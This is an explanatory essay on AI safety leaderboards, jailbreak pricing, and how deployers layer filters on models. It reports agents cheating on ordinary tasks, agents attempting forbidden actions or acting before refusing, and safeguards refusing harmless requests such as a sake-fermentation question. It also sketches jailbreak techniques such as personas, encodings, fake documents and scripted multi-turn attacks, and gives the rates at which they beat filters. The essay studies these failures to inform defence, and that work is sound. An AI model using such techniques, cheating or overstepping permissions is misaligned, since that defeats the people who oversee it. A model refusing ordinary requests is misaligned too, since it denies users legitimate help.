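In 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford University made an early attempt to compare models on the same safety tests. In *HELM Safety*, they ran five existing benchmarks on 24 models, none of which previously had complete published results on all five. One benchmark, a test of social bias, had 58,492 questions and another had 100 prompts, so pooling all the prompts would have given the first 59% of the weight and the second 0.1%.

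HELM Safety's six categories were violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception, with none for weapons or hacking. FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, covers only weapons and hacking. Even a deserved first place on one may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would do on the other.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI ranks models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable template that works on most harmful requests in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which starts with 67 techniques collected mostly from public sources. They include invented personas, text encodings and fake technical documents with gaps for the model to fill. A program combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red teamer put together 500 more by hand. None of the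 attacks adapts to the model's replies.

To reach the final test, an attack must succeed on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. It counts as universal if it then succeeds on at least 54 (75%) of the domain's full set of 72 requests.

The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The headline prices of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are the cost of each search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. Of the red teamer's 500 attacks, 385 were universal on Grok, 231 on Gemini, and none on the other two models.

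The 75% threshold hides near misses. An attack that works on 53 of the 72 requests doesn't count, so a model on which dozens of attacks reached 70% would have the same headline result as one on which no attack worked. The full report also gives average success rates, but the price doesn't reflect them.

When testing finds no universal jailbreaks for a model, FAR.AI gives a lower bound of about $14,000 on the cost of finding one. The bound is calculated in the same way as an upper limit on a failure rate after a test with no failures. If none of 1,000 random attacks is universal, the true share of universal attacks is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker drawing at random would need to test at least 333 on average. A lucky attacker could find a universal jailbreak on the first try, and an attacker using a different method might spend far less. The bound is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6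 Sol, so it can't show which is harder to break.

### Prices by domain

Timm and colleagues also estimate a price for each domain, assuming an attacker who tests each candidate cheaply before paying for a full test:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
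| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |

A single ranking summarises this table fairly well, because Grok is easier to break than Gemini in four domains and no model does worse than Grok in any domain. But a group worried only about biological weapons would see no difference between the four models.

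FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives a much lower price of $24 for cyber on Grok and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. In the table, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke. The $24 is a simple average, like the $58, while the table's measure also discounts near-duplicate jailbreaks and those that barely pass the threshold, which may explain the reversal. The data don't firmly establish which of Grok's domains is weakest.

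The average price of a jailbreak that was universal in at least one domain was $58. The announcement also says $58 was enough for an attack that worked "across every domain we tested", but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

The automated evaluators could account for part of that result in biology. They missed 24% of all replies that people labelled as successful jailbreaks, with miss rates of 33% in biology and 11% in cyber, so undercounting is a bigger risk in biology. If they missed a third of the successes of every biology attack, even an attack that always worked would score about 67% and fail the threshold. They must miss fewer successes on strong attacks, because they identified ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, an earlier version.

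Timm and colleagues provide better evidence that the difference is real. They also sent the requests without a jailbreak and recorded how many the provider blocked before the model began to answer. Gemini's provider blocked at least 97% of biology requests and at most 3% in any other domain. Grok's blocked more than 80% in biology, 39% in chemistry and at most 8% elsewhere. This strongly supports the explanation that developers build separate filters for particular harms.

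Filters on incoming requests are only part of the explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol's provider blocked at least 80% of biology and cyber requests but at most 20% of the others, and the model still had no universal jailbreaks in any domain. Refusal training or other safeguards must have stopped the rest.

Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, concludes that the developers of Grok and Gemini can evidently harden one domain but haven't applied the same protection to other domains. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, similarly attributes recent improvements to targeted investment by companies rather than to more capable models.

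### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the ranking. A model fails the standard if any known or easily discoverable attack of the kinds it lists can reliably extract usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI says developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several companies already use.

FAR.AI itself says the standard is much better at identifying weak models than at certifying strong ones. A model with 63 universal jailbreaks clearly falls short, even without a precise estimate. Passing means less because version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the target, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

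Timm and colleagues also argue that a model with weak safeguards here is probably weak on other harms, because developers have put the most effort into preventing help with bioweapons and hacking. That's plausible, but strong safeguards here don't imply strong safeguards against other harms. Claude Fable 5 had no universal jailbreaks in this test, yet it failed on 21.7% of misinformation requests in Franco's test.

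### Refusing harmless requests

FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't test harmless requests, so a model that refused every request would come first. Claude Fable 5's provider blocked 100% of the plain harmful requests in all five domains, but its safeguards also affected at least one harmless question. In the interview, Gleave describes asking the model how sake is fermented, which the service treated as a biology question and passed to an older model.

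The company Artificial Analysis tries to balance the two kinds of error in its Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026. *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists the index's five evaluations, which are adapted versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) and the company's own test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers, with the first share weighted more heavily.

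Suppose refusals count twice as much as harmless answers. The actual weights don't matter for the point.

score = (2 × harmful requests refused + harmless requests answered) ÷ 3

If a score counts refusals of harmful requests twice, a model that refuses 95% of them and answers 65% of harmless requests gets (2 × 95 + 65) ÷ 3 = 85, the same as a model with 85% on both. The first model lets through a third as many harmful requests, but the second turns away fewer than half as many legitimate users. A company selling software to biology teachers would probably want the second model, while a general chatbot open to anyone might need the first. The first would rank higher on refusals alone, and the second on harmless answers alone.

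The harmless requests in the index cover the same types of harm as the harmful ones. This is a good design because an overbroad biology filter blocks questions about fermentation, not poetry. Scale Labs applies the idea more strictly in FORTRESS by pairing every adversarial prompt with its own harmless counterpart.

Two other choices limit how useful the index is to a buyer. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as offensive hacking, child abuse and weapons, and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy for now. Also, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. That setup is realistic for an attacker who can download the weights, but a deployer who puts a filter in front of an open-weight model would get a different result from the published one.

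### Separate results for each risk

Gray Swan avoids the weighting problem by publishing no overall score in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. The tracker has 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas, including chemical and biological weapons, security, harmful content and bias. Three recent models show what separate results can add:

| | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
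| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns give the chance that one jailbreak attempt succeeds. The third gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Such cheating is a failure of the model's own conduct rather than misuse.

The models rank in the same order in all three columns, so for these models and tests a single ranking would keep the order but hide the size of the gaps. Gemini's rate is about twice Astra's on biological misuse, four times on chemical misuse and ten times on cheating.

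Averaging a model's available results isn't a safe way to get an overall score. The tracker lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra, nine for GPT-6.2 Sol and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Averages over such different sets of tests could rank the models incorrectly, just as unequal mixes of hard and easy prompts can.

### Agents that act before refusing

Arena, a company known for ranking models by users' votes, released a preview of an agent safety leaderboard on 3 December 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), Arena took 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one five times to 15 open-weight models. The models could use tools inside a sandbox with no internet connection. Another model judged whether the agent had helped.

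The agents complied in about 15% of runs. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small (made by the American company Thinking Machines) to 44.2% for M3.1 Flash (made by the Chinese company MiniMax).

M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five tries with 68.3% of requests. If the model had the same 44.2% chance of complying with every request on each try, that figure would be about 95%. The model must therefore comply fairly consistently with some requests and refuse others, and a single average can't show which.

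The agents complied more often with scams (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%). Because the requests came from real users, this result is a better guide to everyday misuse than one based on researcher-written requests, though it still reflects Arena's selection. It also differs from *EvoFlint*, which found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were both very weak on cybercrime. Arena's two figures are averages over all 15 models, so they don't show whether every model is weaker on scams or only some are.

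An agent's first step mattered more than the type of harm. When it began by using a tool, it went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it began with text. In 29.5% of cases, the agent took some action before refusing. These cases are about twice as common as compliance, so the compliance rate apparently leaves most of them out. For a deployer whose agent can send money or delete files, an action before a refusal could be as bad as no refusal.

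Arena hasn't yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini in this way, so the preview can't show whether open-weight models are less safe than closed ones.

### Ranks that mean very little

F5, which sells AI security products, publishes the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI). F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* describes it as a measure of how vulnerable a model is to common jailbreaks and prompt injections. F5 scores resistance in longer agent tasks separately, so even its composite score isn't meant to cover everything.

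F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* gives CASI scores to two decimal places. In its top ten, Claude Sonnet 5 is first with 98.00, well ahead of Claude Haiku 5.5 with 94.61. The next three models score 93.31, 93.21 and 93.05. Qwen 3.8-Max is sixth with 92.31 and Claude Fable 5.1 is seventh with 92.30. If CASI were a simple pass rate, it would take about 110 million prompts per model to reliably distinguish the sixth model from the seventh, and about a million per model to distinguish the third from the fourth.

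0DIN, which tests models against jailbreaks that researchers have confirmed, at least publishes its counts. Its *LLM rankings* list GPT-5.4 as the most vulnerable model, with 492 successes in 1,385 attempts (36%), followed by Grok 4.20 with 465 in 1,385 (34%). The gap is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.5, so their order could easily be due to chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash is third, with 309 successes in 1,683 attempts (18%). Even if all its successes had fallen within 1,385 attempts, its rate would be only 22%, so the gap between second and third place is probably real.

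GPT-5.4's ranks also mean little without details of the attacks used. It is the most vulnerable model on 0DIN's list and the fourth safest on F5's. The attack success rate against it was 2.7% with Cisco's single prompts and 59.7% with *EvoFlint*'s evolving plans. These results don't contradict each other, because the testers used different requests and attacks.

0DIN also ranks the most jailbroken model families over the previous six months. GPT is fifth on that list, even though GPT-5.4 is the most vulnerable single model. In an earlier version, 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*, two Meta model lines led the list, with GPT third and Grok fourth. The Meta lines have since left the top five, and Grok is now first. A family's position therefore depends heavily on which models and jailbreaks 0DIN has tested recently.

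### What a ranking rewards

Developers who care about their leaderboard position have a reason to work on the weaknesses where the score is easiest to improve. Suppose a leaderboard averages five harm categories and a model fails on 40% of requests in each. A broad filter that cuts the failure rate to zero in two categories would lower the average from 40% to 24% without making the model safer in the other three.

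Strengthening biology safeguards is probably an easier way for a developer to improve its ranking than strengthening cyber safeguards. According to the Cognitive Revolution interview, a developer can refuse many innocent biology questions but can't do the same with programming. Malicious software can look much like an ordinary operating system driver in code, and coding agents bring in much of the revenue. A ranking with equal weights would reward both improvements equally, although the developer would lose far more business by strengthening cyber safeguards.

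A ranking that counts only successful attacks also rewards developers for making their models refuse more requests. Counting refusals of harmless requests reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. With the two-to-one weights in the earlier example, a developer would improve a model's score by adding a filter that stops one more harmful request in every 100, as long as it blocks fewer than two more harmless ones in every 100.

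Developers can also tune a model to the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the share of private data in another of its rankings, the Decision Index, from 25% to 45%, partly to prevent this. Its Safety Index uses four public tests, so it is more exposed to gaming. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which helps keep them out of training data. But outsiders then can't check whether the items are valid, and badly chosen requests can make a model appear to have a weakness it doesn't have.

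Some tuning makes models safer. If a developer blocks every technique on FAR.AI's list, real attackers can't use those techniques either. Tuning is harmful when developers train on the particular requests in a test or neglect categories that don't count toward the score. None of these leaderboards provides evidence that a developer has done either, so for now these are predictions based on developers' incentives.

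### The case for a single number

A buyer comparing 20 models won't read 20 vulnerability profiles, and neither will the public, so someone will summarise them. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, covered what appears to be Gray Swan's tracker with a headline adding that open models fared worst. If the testers don't provide an overall result, journalists and salespeople will choose one, probably with less care.

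Large differences in success rate between models are also real and important. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. No plausible change to the judge or the mix of requests would explain all of that difference. FAR.AI's ranking of models also stayed the same under every change that Timm and colleagues made to the cost formula, although the prices changed a lot. For Grok, the median price over the five domains went from $120 to $925 depending on how the attacker screened candidates.

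A single number can also put pressure on developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026) finds that almost all leading developers report capability benchmarks but that responsible-AI benchmarking isn't keeping up. An outside ranking lets buyers compare models that developers describe in incompatible ways. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its standard in public purchasing, which would be hard with a long table of rates.

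These are good arguments for publishing an overall result, but they don't justify reporting it to two decimal places or strictly ranking models with similar results. Broad bands would serve buyers better. Timm and colleagues already use them for their domain prices: weak below $500, moderate from $500 to $5,000 and strong above that. Cutoffs do separate some similar results, as when Gemini's $581 for cyber counts as moderate while its $393 for radiological and nuclear weapons counts as weak. But if the overall result were given as a band, with the worst category beside it, buyers could spot a serious gap without reading the whole profile.

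### Attackers can pick the weakest model

FAR.AI's main argument is that society's protection, unlike any one buyer's, depends on the weakest frontier model within reach, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. On this view, the right summary is the lowest price of a successful attack on any of these models in each domain, rather than an average over models or the score of the model in first place.

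With the four models FAR.AI tested, that price is $102 for chemical weapons and $206 for cyber, but more than $14,200 for biology. Better safeguards on Claude or GPT wouldn't change the chemical weapons or cyber prices. Choosing among models also helps an attacker with many different requests, as Scale AI's comparison of 26 models showed.

The reassuring figure for biology does not hold for all open-weight models. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that low-skill attackers could break the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, including biology. One public jailbreak for the previous version worked unchanged. If such a model is good enough for an attacker's purpose, stronger safeguards on Grok and Gemini would do little to stop them.

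However, an attacker who needs the most capable model can't switch to a weaker one, and FAR.AI doesn't measure how accurate the replies are or how much they would help an attacker. So the argument is weaker for tasks that only the newest models can do than for tasks that many models can already do. A fairer test would find the easiest jailbreak among models capable of the task, which would require testing capability and safeguards together.

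Switching models also takes time, and repeated attempts give providers a chance to notice. FAR.AI describes this as a race to detect attackers before they find a vulnerable model. Gleave doubts that banning accounts slows attackers much, because they can buy cheap replacements from resellers, and suggests requiring a minimum deposit to open an account.

A company choosing a model can't stop attackers from using someone else's product, but it has to deal with what its own product helps them do. The differences between models therefore still matter to the company, even if the weakest model remains available to everyone.

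## Should deployers fit their safeguards to each model?

A deployer can't retrain a closed model, but can decide much of what surrounds it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a deployment as six parts: the model, its input text, the data it can reach, its tools, its authority to act, and human oversight. Two products built on the same model can therefore differ a lot in security.

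### What a deployer can change

The deployer chooses the model and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message. The deployer can also filter inputs and outputs, restrict the model's tools, monitor conversations, and route some requests to another model or to a person. Only the developer can change a closed model's training or the filters on the developer's own service.

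The deployer of an open-weight model can also fine-tune it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* that fine-tuned protection lasts and adds little to running costs, but that each model needs its own fine-tuning. Many alternatives avoid this by making extra model calls for every request, which costs money and slows replies.

Some of these measures reduce successful attacks far more than others. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), attacks succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards. The rate was 75% with a prompt that primed the model to refuse, and four other measures also made no clear difference. A guard model, a separate model trained to recognise harmful text, cut the rate to 3%.

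Restricting a model's tools limits what it can do without changing its behaviour. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden actions in 82% of cases in one set of tests, but external checks stopped half of these attempts, so 41% of cases ended in a violation. A deployer should record blocked attempts as well as completed ones, because the blocked attempts show what would happen if a permission check failed.

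### The same filter on different models

The main argument for tailoring is that a filter costs about the same on every model, while its benefit depends on what the model would have done without it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, put the same filters in front of several models. In one test they sent 100 harmful requests as images, with these attack success rates:

| | No filter | Filter that reads images | Two text-only filters |
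|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 60% | 2% | 59% and 61% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 6% | 0% | 4% and 4% |

The image-reading filter prevented 58 failures on Pixtral and six on Qwen, which refused most of the requests without a filter. The text-only filters blocked none of the images, so the small changes in their columns are due to chance.

When the requests arrived as text, WildGuard, one of the text-only filters, blocked all 100, but Qwen had failed on only three of them without a filter. The paper's figures imply that WildGuard also blocked 13% of ordinary harmless requests and 78% of harmless requests chosen because they are hard to classify. Llama Guard 3, the other text-only filter, blocked 81% of the harmful requests, about 1% of the ordinary harmless ones, and about 10% of the hard-to-classify ones. With Qwen, a deployer would accept WildGuard's false alarms to prevent three failures in 100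 requests. The same false alarms might be worth accepting for a model that failed on 60.

These are small open-weight models. Each rate comes from only 100 requests, but the difference between preventing 58 failures and preventing six is much too large to be due to chance.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) addresses a different fault, sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It advises deployers to calibrate countermeasures separately for each model and to test the model, prompt and surrounding software together.

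### Defences that work unevenly across harms

Tailoring makes more sense if a general defence protects against some harms much less well than others. *MultiBreak*, from researchers at Simon Fraser University and Microsoft, examined this for attacks spread over a conversation. The researchers collected 2,665 distinct harmful aims from existing tests, then trained models to write conversations pursuing them. They kept the conversations that worked on several target models, rewrote some of the borderline ones, and used the successes to train the next round of attacking models. This produced 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns, in nine broad harm categories and 26 narrow ones.

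They then tested two published defences, giving each attack one try:

| | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 71.0% | 62.1% |
| NBF-LLM | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| X-Boundary | not possible | 18.1% |

X-Boundary needs an extra component trained for each model, so a deployer can't use it on a closed one. NBF-LLM removed 73% of GPT-4.1 mini's failures and 61% of Llama's, which reversed their ranking by failure rate. But the judge's errors may explain the reversal. People who checked a sample of replies found that the judge had missed more harmful ones from GPT-4.1 mini than from Llama. Correcting for the error rates in that sample would put both models' failure rates at about 25% with the defence.

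The defences also changed which categories were most vulnerable. Without a defence, attacks succeeded at least 79% of the time on cyber intrusion, phishing, child abuse, and risky medical or financial advice. With either defence, cyber intrusion had one of the lowest success rates, along with weapons and fraud, while regulated advice (such as medical, legal and financial questions), adult content and harmful speech had the highest. A company worried about hacking would therefore benefit more from these defences than one running a health information service.

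*MultiBreak*'s appendix gives this order without a rate for each category, and doesn't separate the two models. Some of the remaining failures on advice may also reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. On one target model, two judges agreed on only 22% of cases of unlicensed legal advice, compared with 91% for financial crime. The overall rates are also weighted towards this weakness, because regulated advice makes up 25% of the attacks but only 8% of the aims the researchers started with.

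*GuardSet-X* (2025) tested 19 guard models, which are used as filters, and found that many performed much better in some risk categories than in others. Newer ones covered more risks but sometimes did worse on common ones. A deployer needs a filter that is strong where the model is weak, but neither *MultiBreak* nor the main results of Zhang and colleagues give rates for each combination of filter, model and harm category. For now, deployers who want to match a filter to their model have to measure those rates themselves.

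Deployers can tailor some safeguards to a model without using a filter. In *MultiBreak*, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 8B rarely refused, and they kept discussing the risky subject even after a warning or refusal. Llama 3.1 refused briefly and stopped. A deployer using GPT-4.1 mini could end a conversation or pass it to a person after the first refusal. This would be simple to set up, though *MultiBreak* didn't test it.

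### Why a filter's own score doesn't settle the matter

An attack on a filtered model has to get past the filter and then past the model:

system's ASR = share of attacks that pass the filter × model's failure rate on those attacks

A filter's benefit depends on how often the model fails on the attacks that get past it, which can differ from the model's failure rate on all attacks. Suppose a filter blocks 80% of attacks, and the model on its own fails on 20%. If the two fail independently, the system fails on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of attacks. If the attacks that get past the filter are exactly the ones the model fails on, the system still fails on 20% and the filter has no benefit. If the filter blocks every attack the model would have failed on, the system fails on none. The system's failure rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 20% given the same two scores, so a deployer has to test the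 filter and model together.

Zhang and colleagues measured how many of a system's refusals come from its filter rather than its model. The filter WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 disguised written requests, and the two models behind it refused another 34 to 44. If only the total were reported, readers would attribute all of these refusals to the filter. WildGuard blocked 98 of every 100 when the researchers gave it the plain request behind the disguise, but no filter in a real product is given that text. For another defence, removing this advantage reduced the largest measured benefit from 63 percentage points to 3. Deployers should therefore ask anyone selling a filter exactly what text it was given during testing.

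*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) makes the most direct case that passing a safeguard evaluation doesn't show that the safeguard made a deployment safer. It tested biology assistants, where the same knowledge can serve research or harm, on hazardous requests and matched harmless ones. Two set-ups built on Anthropic's Opus passed a test of telling the two apart. The researchers then separated the effect of the provider's own blocking from that of the controllers added downstream. The provider's blocking contributed 55.3 percentage points and the two controllers contributed −4.3 and 0.0, so a deployer who bought either controller because its set-up passed would have gained no benefit from it.

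The researchers made this split after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. It also covers one fixed benchmark. A simple remedy is to run the same test with and without the added safeguard.

Counting blocked requests can also overstate the risk, because an attack that passes the filter may still cause no harm. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns robots and similar systems, tests different filters on the same agent. It reports separately how often a filter misses an unsafe instruction, how often the harm then occurs, and how often the filter blocks a safe instruction. Xin, Chen and colleagues observe in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that earlier jailbreak studies tested models without the filters that products normally have. Cisco's test has the same limitation.

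Routing can go wrong in the same way. A router that sends easy requests to a cheap model may be right nearly all the time, but *RADE* (2026) points out that its few errors could occur in the most serious cases. A test of the whole system needs enough serious cases to detect such errors.

### The case for one common set

A deployer could instead use the same safeguards on every model. One reason is that models' weaknesses change with each release. Fable 5.1, for example, was much weaker against persuasion than Fable 5. But *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) notes that old test results don't carry over to a materially changed system, which is a reason to retest common safeguards too. An unchanged filter can become more or less useful when the model behind it changes.

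Attackers also adapt. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built a set of filters that held the attack success rate to 0% on requests for catastrophic misuse, but an attack designed for such filters reached 71%. Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models, and according to Failure First's summary, the best one fell from 91% on benchmark prompts to 33.8% on novel attacks. These results show that a deployer shouldn't rely on a filter alone, whether it is common to all models or tailored to one. They don't favour common safeguards over tailored ones. If anything, a filter that a company uses on all its models gives attackers one target to study.

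The best argument for a common set of safeguards is that a deployer can only tailor them to weaknesses it has measured. Someone who tested WildGuard only on written requests would have seen it block them all, with no warning that it let every image through. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) illustrates the benefit of broad protection by modelling an attack on a clinical system and scoring how easy it would be under different defences. Strengthening one entry point helped little because the attacker had others. Strengthening several together lowered the ease-of-attack score to 1.62, compared with 2.22 for guardrails at the point of action alone. Adding human approval didn't bring the score below 1.62, though it gave staff a last chance to stop a dangerous action. These scores are calculated, not measured in attacks, but they also give deployers a reason to avoid paying for layers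 that add nothing.

The remaining argument against fitting safeguards to each model is that they are hard to maintain. A company with four products and five models has 20 combinations, and testing and maintaining different safeguards for each would take a lot of work. It takes much less work if all 20 share a baseline and only a few have an extra filter, which is the sensible arrangement for most deployers. The baseline covers grave harms and weaknesses nobody has found yet, much as FAR.AI's minimum standard does for developers, and they add the extra filter where a test has found a large weakness.

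### An invented customer-service agent

Suppose an online shop wants an agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. The shop expects a million conversations a month, including 100,000 honest refund requests and about 500 attempts at refund fraud. Some people will try to make the agent write abusive text to embarrass the shop. The most serious harms it could cause are leaking another customer's data, encouraging a customer's suicide and helping someone make a weapon.

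The baseline safeguards are the same whichever model the shop uses. The agent can read only the logged-in customer's records, and an employee must approve any refund over $200. A general filter checks inputs and outputs for the serious harms, the shop keeps logs, and staff take over when a customer seems to be in danger.

The shop tests two models with this baseline in place, using 400 attacks for each ordinary harm and 300 for each grave one:

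| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refund fraud | 3% | 14% |
| Abusive text | 4% | 5% |
| Each grave harm | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

The shop also checks that the agents do their job. In *OSGuard* (2026), a test for agents that operate computers, a run succeeds only if the agent completes the task and passes every safety check. By that measure, Model B resolves more complaints, so the shop would like to use it despite the fraud rate.

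It tries a filter that compares each refund claim with the delivery record. With the filter, attacks on Model B succeed 4% of the time instead of 14%. If a successful fraud costs $100 on average, the filter saves 500 × 0.10 × $100 = $5,000 a month.

The filter also wrongly stops 0.5% of honest refund requests, or 500 a month. Each takes $6 of staff time to sort out, or $3,000 in total. That leaves $2,000 to cover the cost of running the filter and the annoyance to customers. On Model A, even a filter that stopped every attack would save only 500 × 0.03 × $100 = $1,500, less than the cost of its false alarms, so the filter is worth having only on the other model.

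Even if the filter caught all 500 fraudsters, at least half of the people it stopped would be honest customers. The shop should therefore use the filter to refer cases to staff, not to refuse refunds outright. The biology assistants may also refuse many harmless requests. In a follow-up test, the upper confidence limits on their refusal rates for matched harmless requests were 51.8% and 40.9%, above the researchers' maximum of 20%.

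*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* explains why better wording rules can't remove this problem. An attacker can copy anything an honest user might write, so a filter that uses only the conversation must either let some attackers through or block some legitimate users. The paper proposes adding evidence that is hard to copy, such as a trusted credential. The shop's filter similarly uses the delivery record, which a fraudster can't easily change.

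Measuring the false alarm rate precisely takes a large test. Ten false alarms in 2,000 honest conversations would give the estimate of 0.5%, but the true rate could be as high as 0.9%, and at that rate false alarms would cost more than the filter saves. Fifty false alarms in 10,000 honest conversations would lower the upper limit to about 0.7%. The shop can measure the rate cheaply by running the filter on old conversations.

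### When to test again

The shop's rule is to retest before any new model version, system prompt, tool or filter goes live. It also retests every three months, in case the provider has changed its own safeguards without announcing a new version. Each retest has four parts:

- **Grave harms.** The shop repeats all 300 attacks for each one, and any failure holds up the change.
- **Ordinary harms.** It repeats the old attacks and adds new ones, with the fraud filter on and then off.
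- **Honest customers.** It measures false alarms and completed tasks again.
- **The extra filter.** The shop keeps it only if it still lowers the fraud rate by more than six percentage points, because 500 × 0.06 × $100 is the $3,000 that its false alarms cost. If attacks succeed more than 10% of the time in another category, the shop looks for a filter for that one.

A failure on a grave harm should lead to a closer look and a bigger test, not automatic rejection. Even a model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 attempts.

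The judge also needs checking. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the main judge refused to grade 240 of 8,003 replies, and a second judge found 167 of those harmful. Counting all 240 as safe would have lowered the measured attack success rates by 7 to 9 percentage points, enough to hide a change that matters to the shop.

Suppose the next version of Model B fails on 5% of fraud attempts without the filter, but on 15% of attempts to get abusive text. The fraud filter could then save at most $2,500 a month, so the shop would drop it, start testing filters for abuse, and keep the baseline unchanged.

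## Should developers have to report results by category?

Most large AI developers publish a system card when they release a model. This document describes the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, and can run to hundreds of pages. Some developers' system cards give buyers more of a model's vulnerability profile than others do.

### What developers publish now

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers child safety, users' wellbeing, bias and integrity, and requests that break the company's usage policy. Anthropic tests single messages and whole conversations, and reports how often the model refuses harmless requests. It tests prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) separately. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's summary of the card for Fable 5, quotes a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injection attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per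 scenario.

OpenAI divides its tests by attack type as well as by harm. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has separate sections for static jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection. A month later, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) still had a heading for multi-turn jailbreaks but none for static ones. According to a Chinese news report on the second card, 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, OpenAI ran the multi-turn attacks at several budgets, and both new models beat GPT-5.6 Sol at every one. The report also says that GPT-6 Sol safely handled 98.0% of requests in the most serious biological and chemical category, up from 95.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%.

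Google's year-old model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave the model's automated content-safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A buyer can't work out the newer model's rates from those changes without knowing the older model's rates.

Even when two companies publish a rate for the same category, each has usually written its own requests, so the rates aren't comparable. A single company's rates aren't always comparable from one card to the next either. Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests for Sonnet 5 to keep up with new forms of attack, which makes the tests more useful but means the results can't be compared with earlier ones.

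### Beam, category by category

A newer and much smaller developer has published more detail. In November 2026 the American company Reflection released its first open-weight model, Beam. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026), it compares Beam with 12 other open-weight models on harmful requests in 15 categories. People wrote all the requests, and about half of the conversations were adversarial. These are the failure rates for three of the models in six categories:

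| | Beam | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 16.7% | 12.6% | 32.9% |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 12.2% | 8.5% | 31.3% |
| Cyber offence | 11.1% | 12.2% | 17.2% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 13.1% | 11.7% | 17.3% |
| Hate and harassment | 10.5% | 16.1% | 6.0% |
| Adult sexual content | 4.0% | 28.6% | 7.8% |
| **Mean of all 15** | 11.1% | 14.3% | 19.4% |

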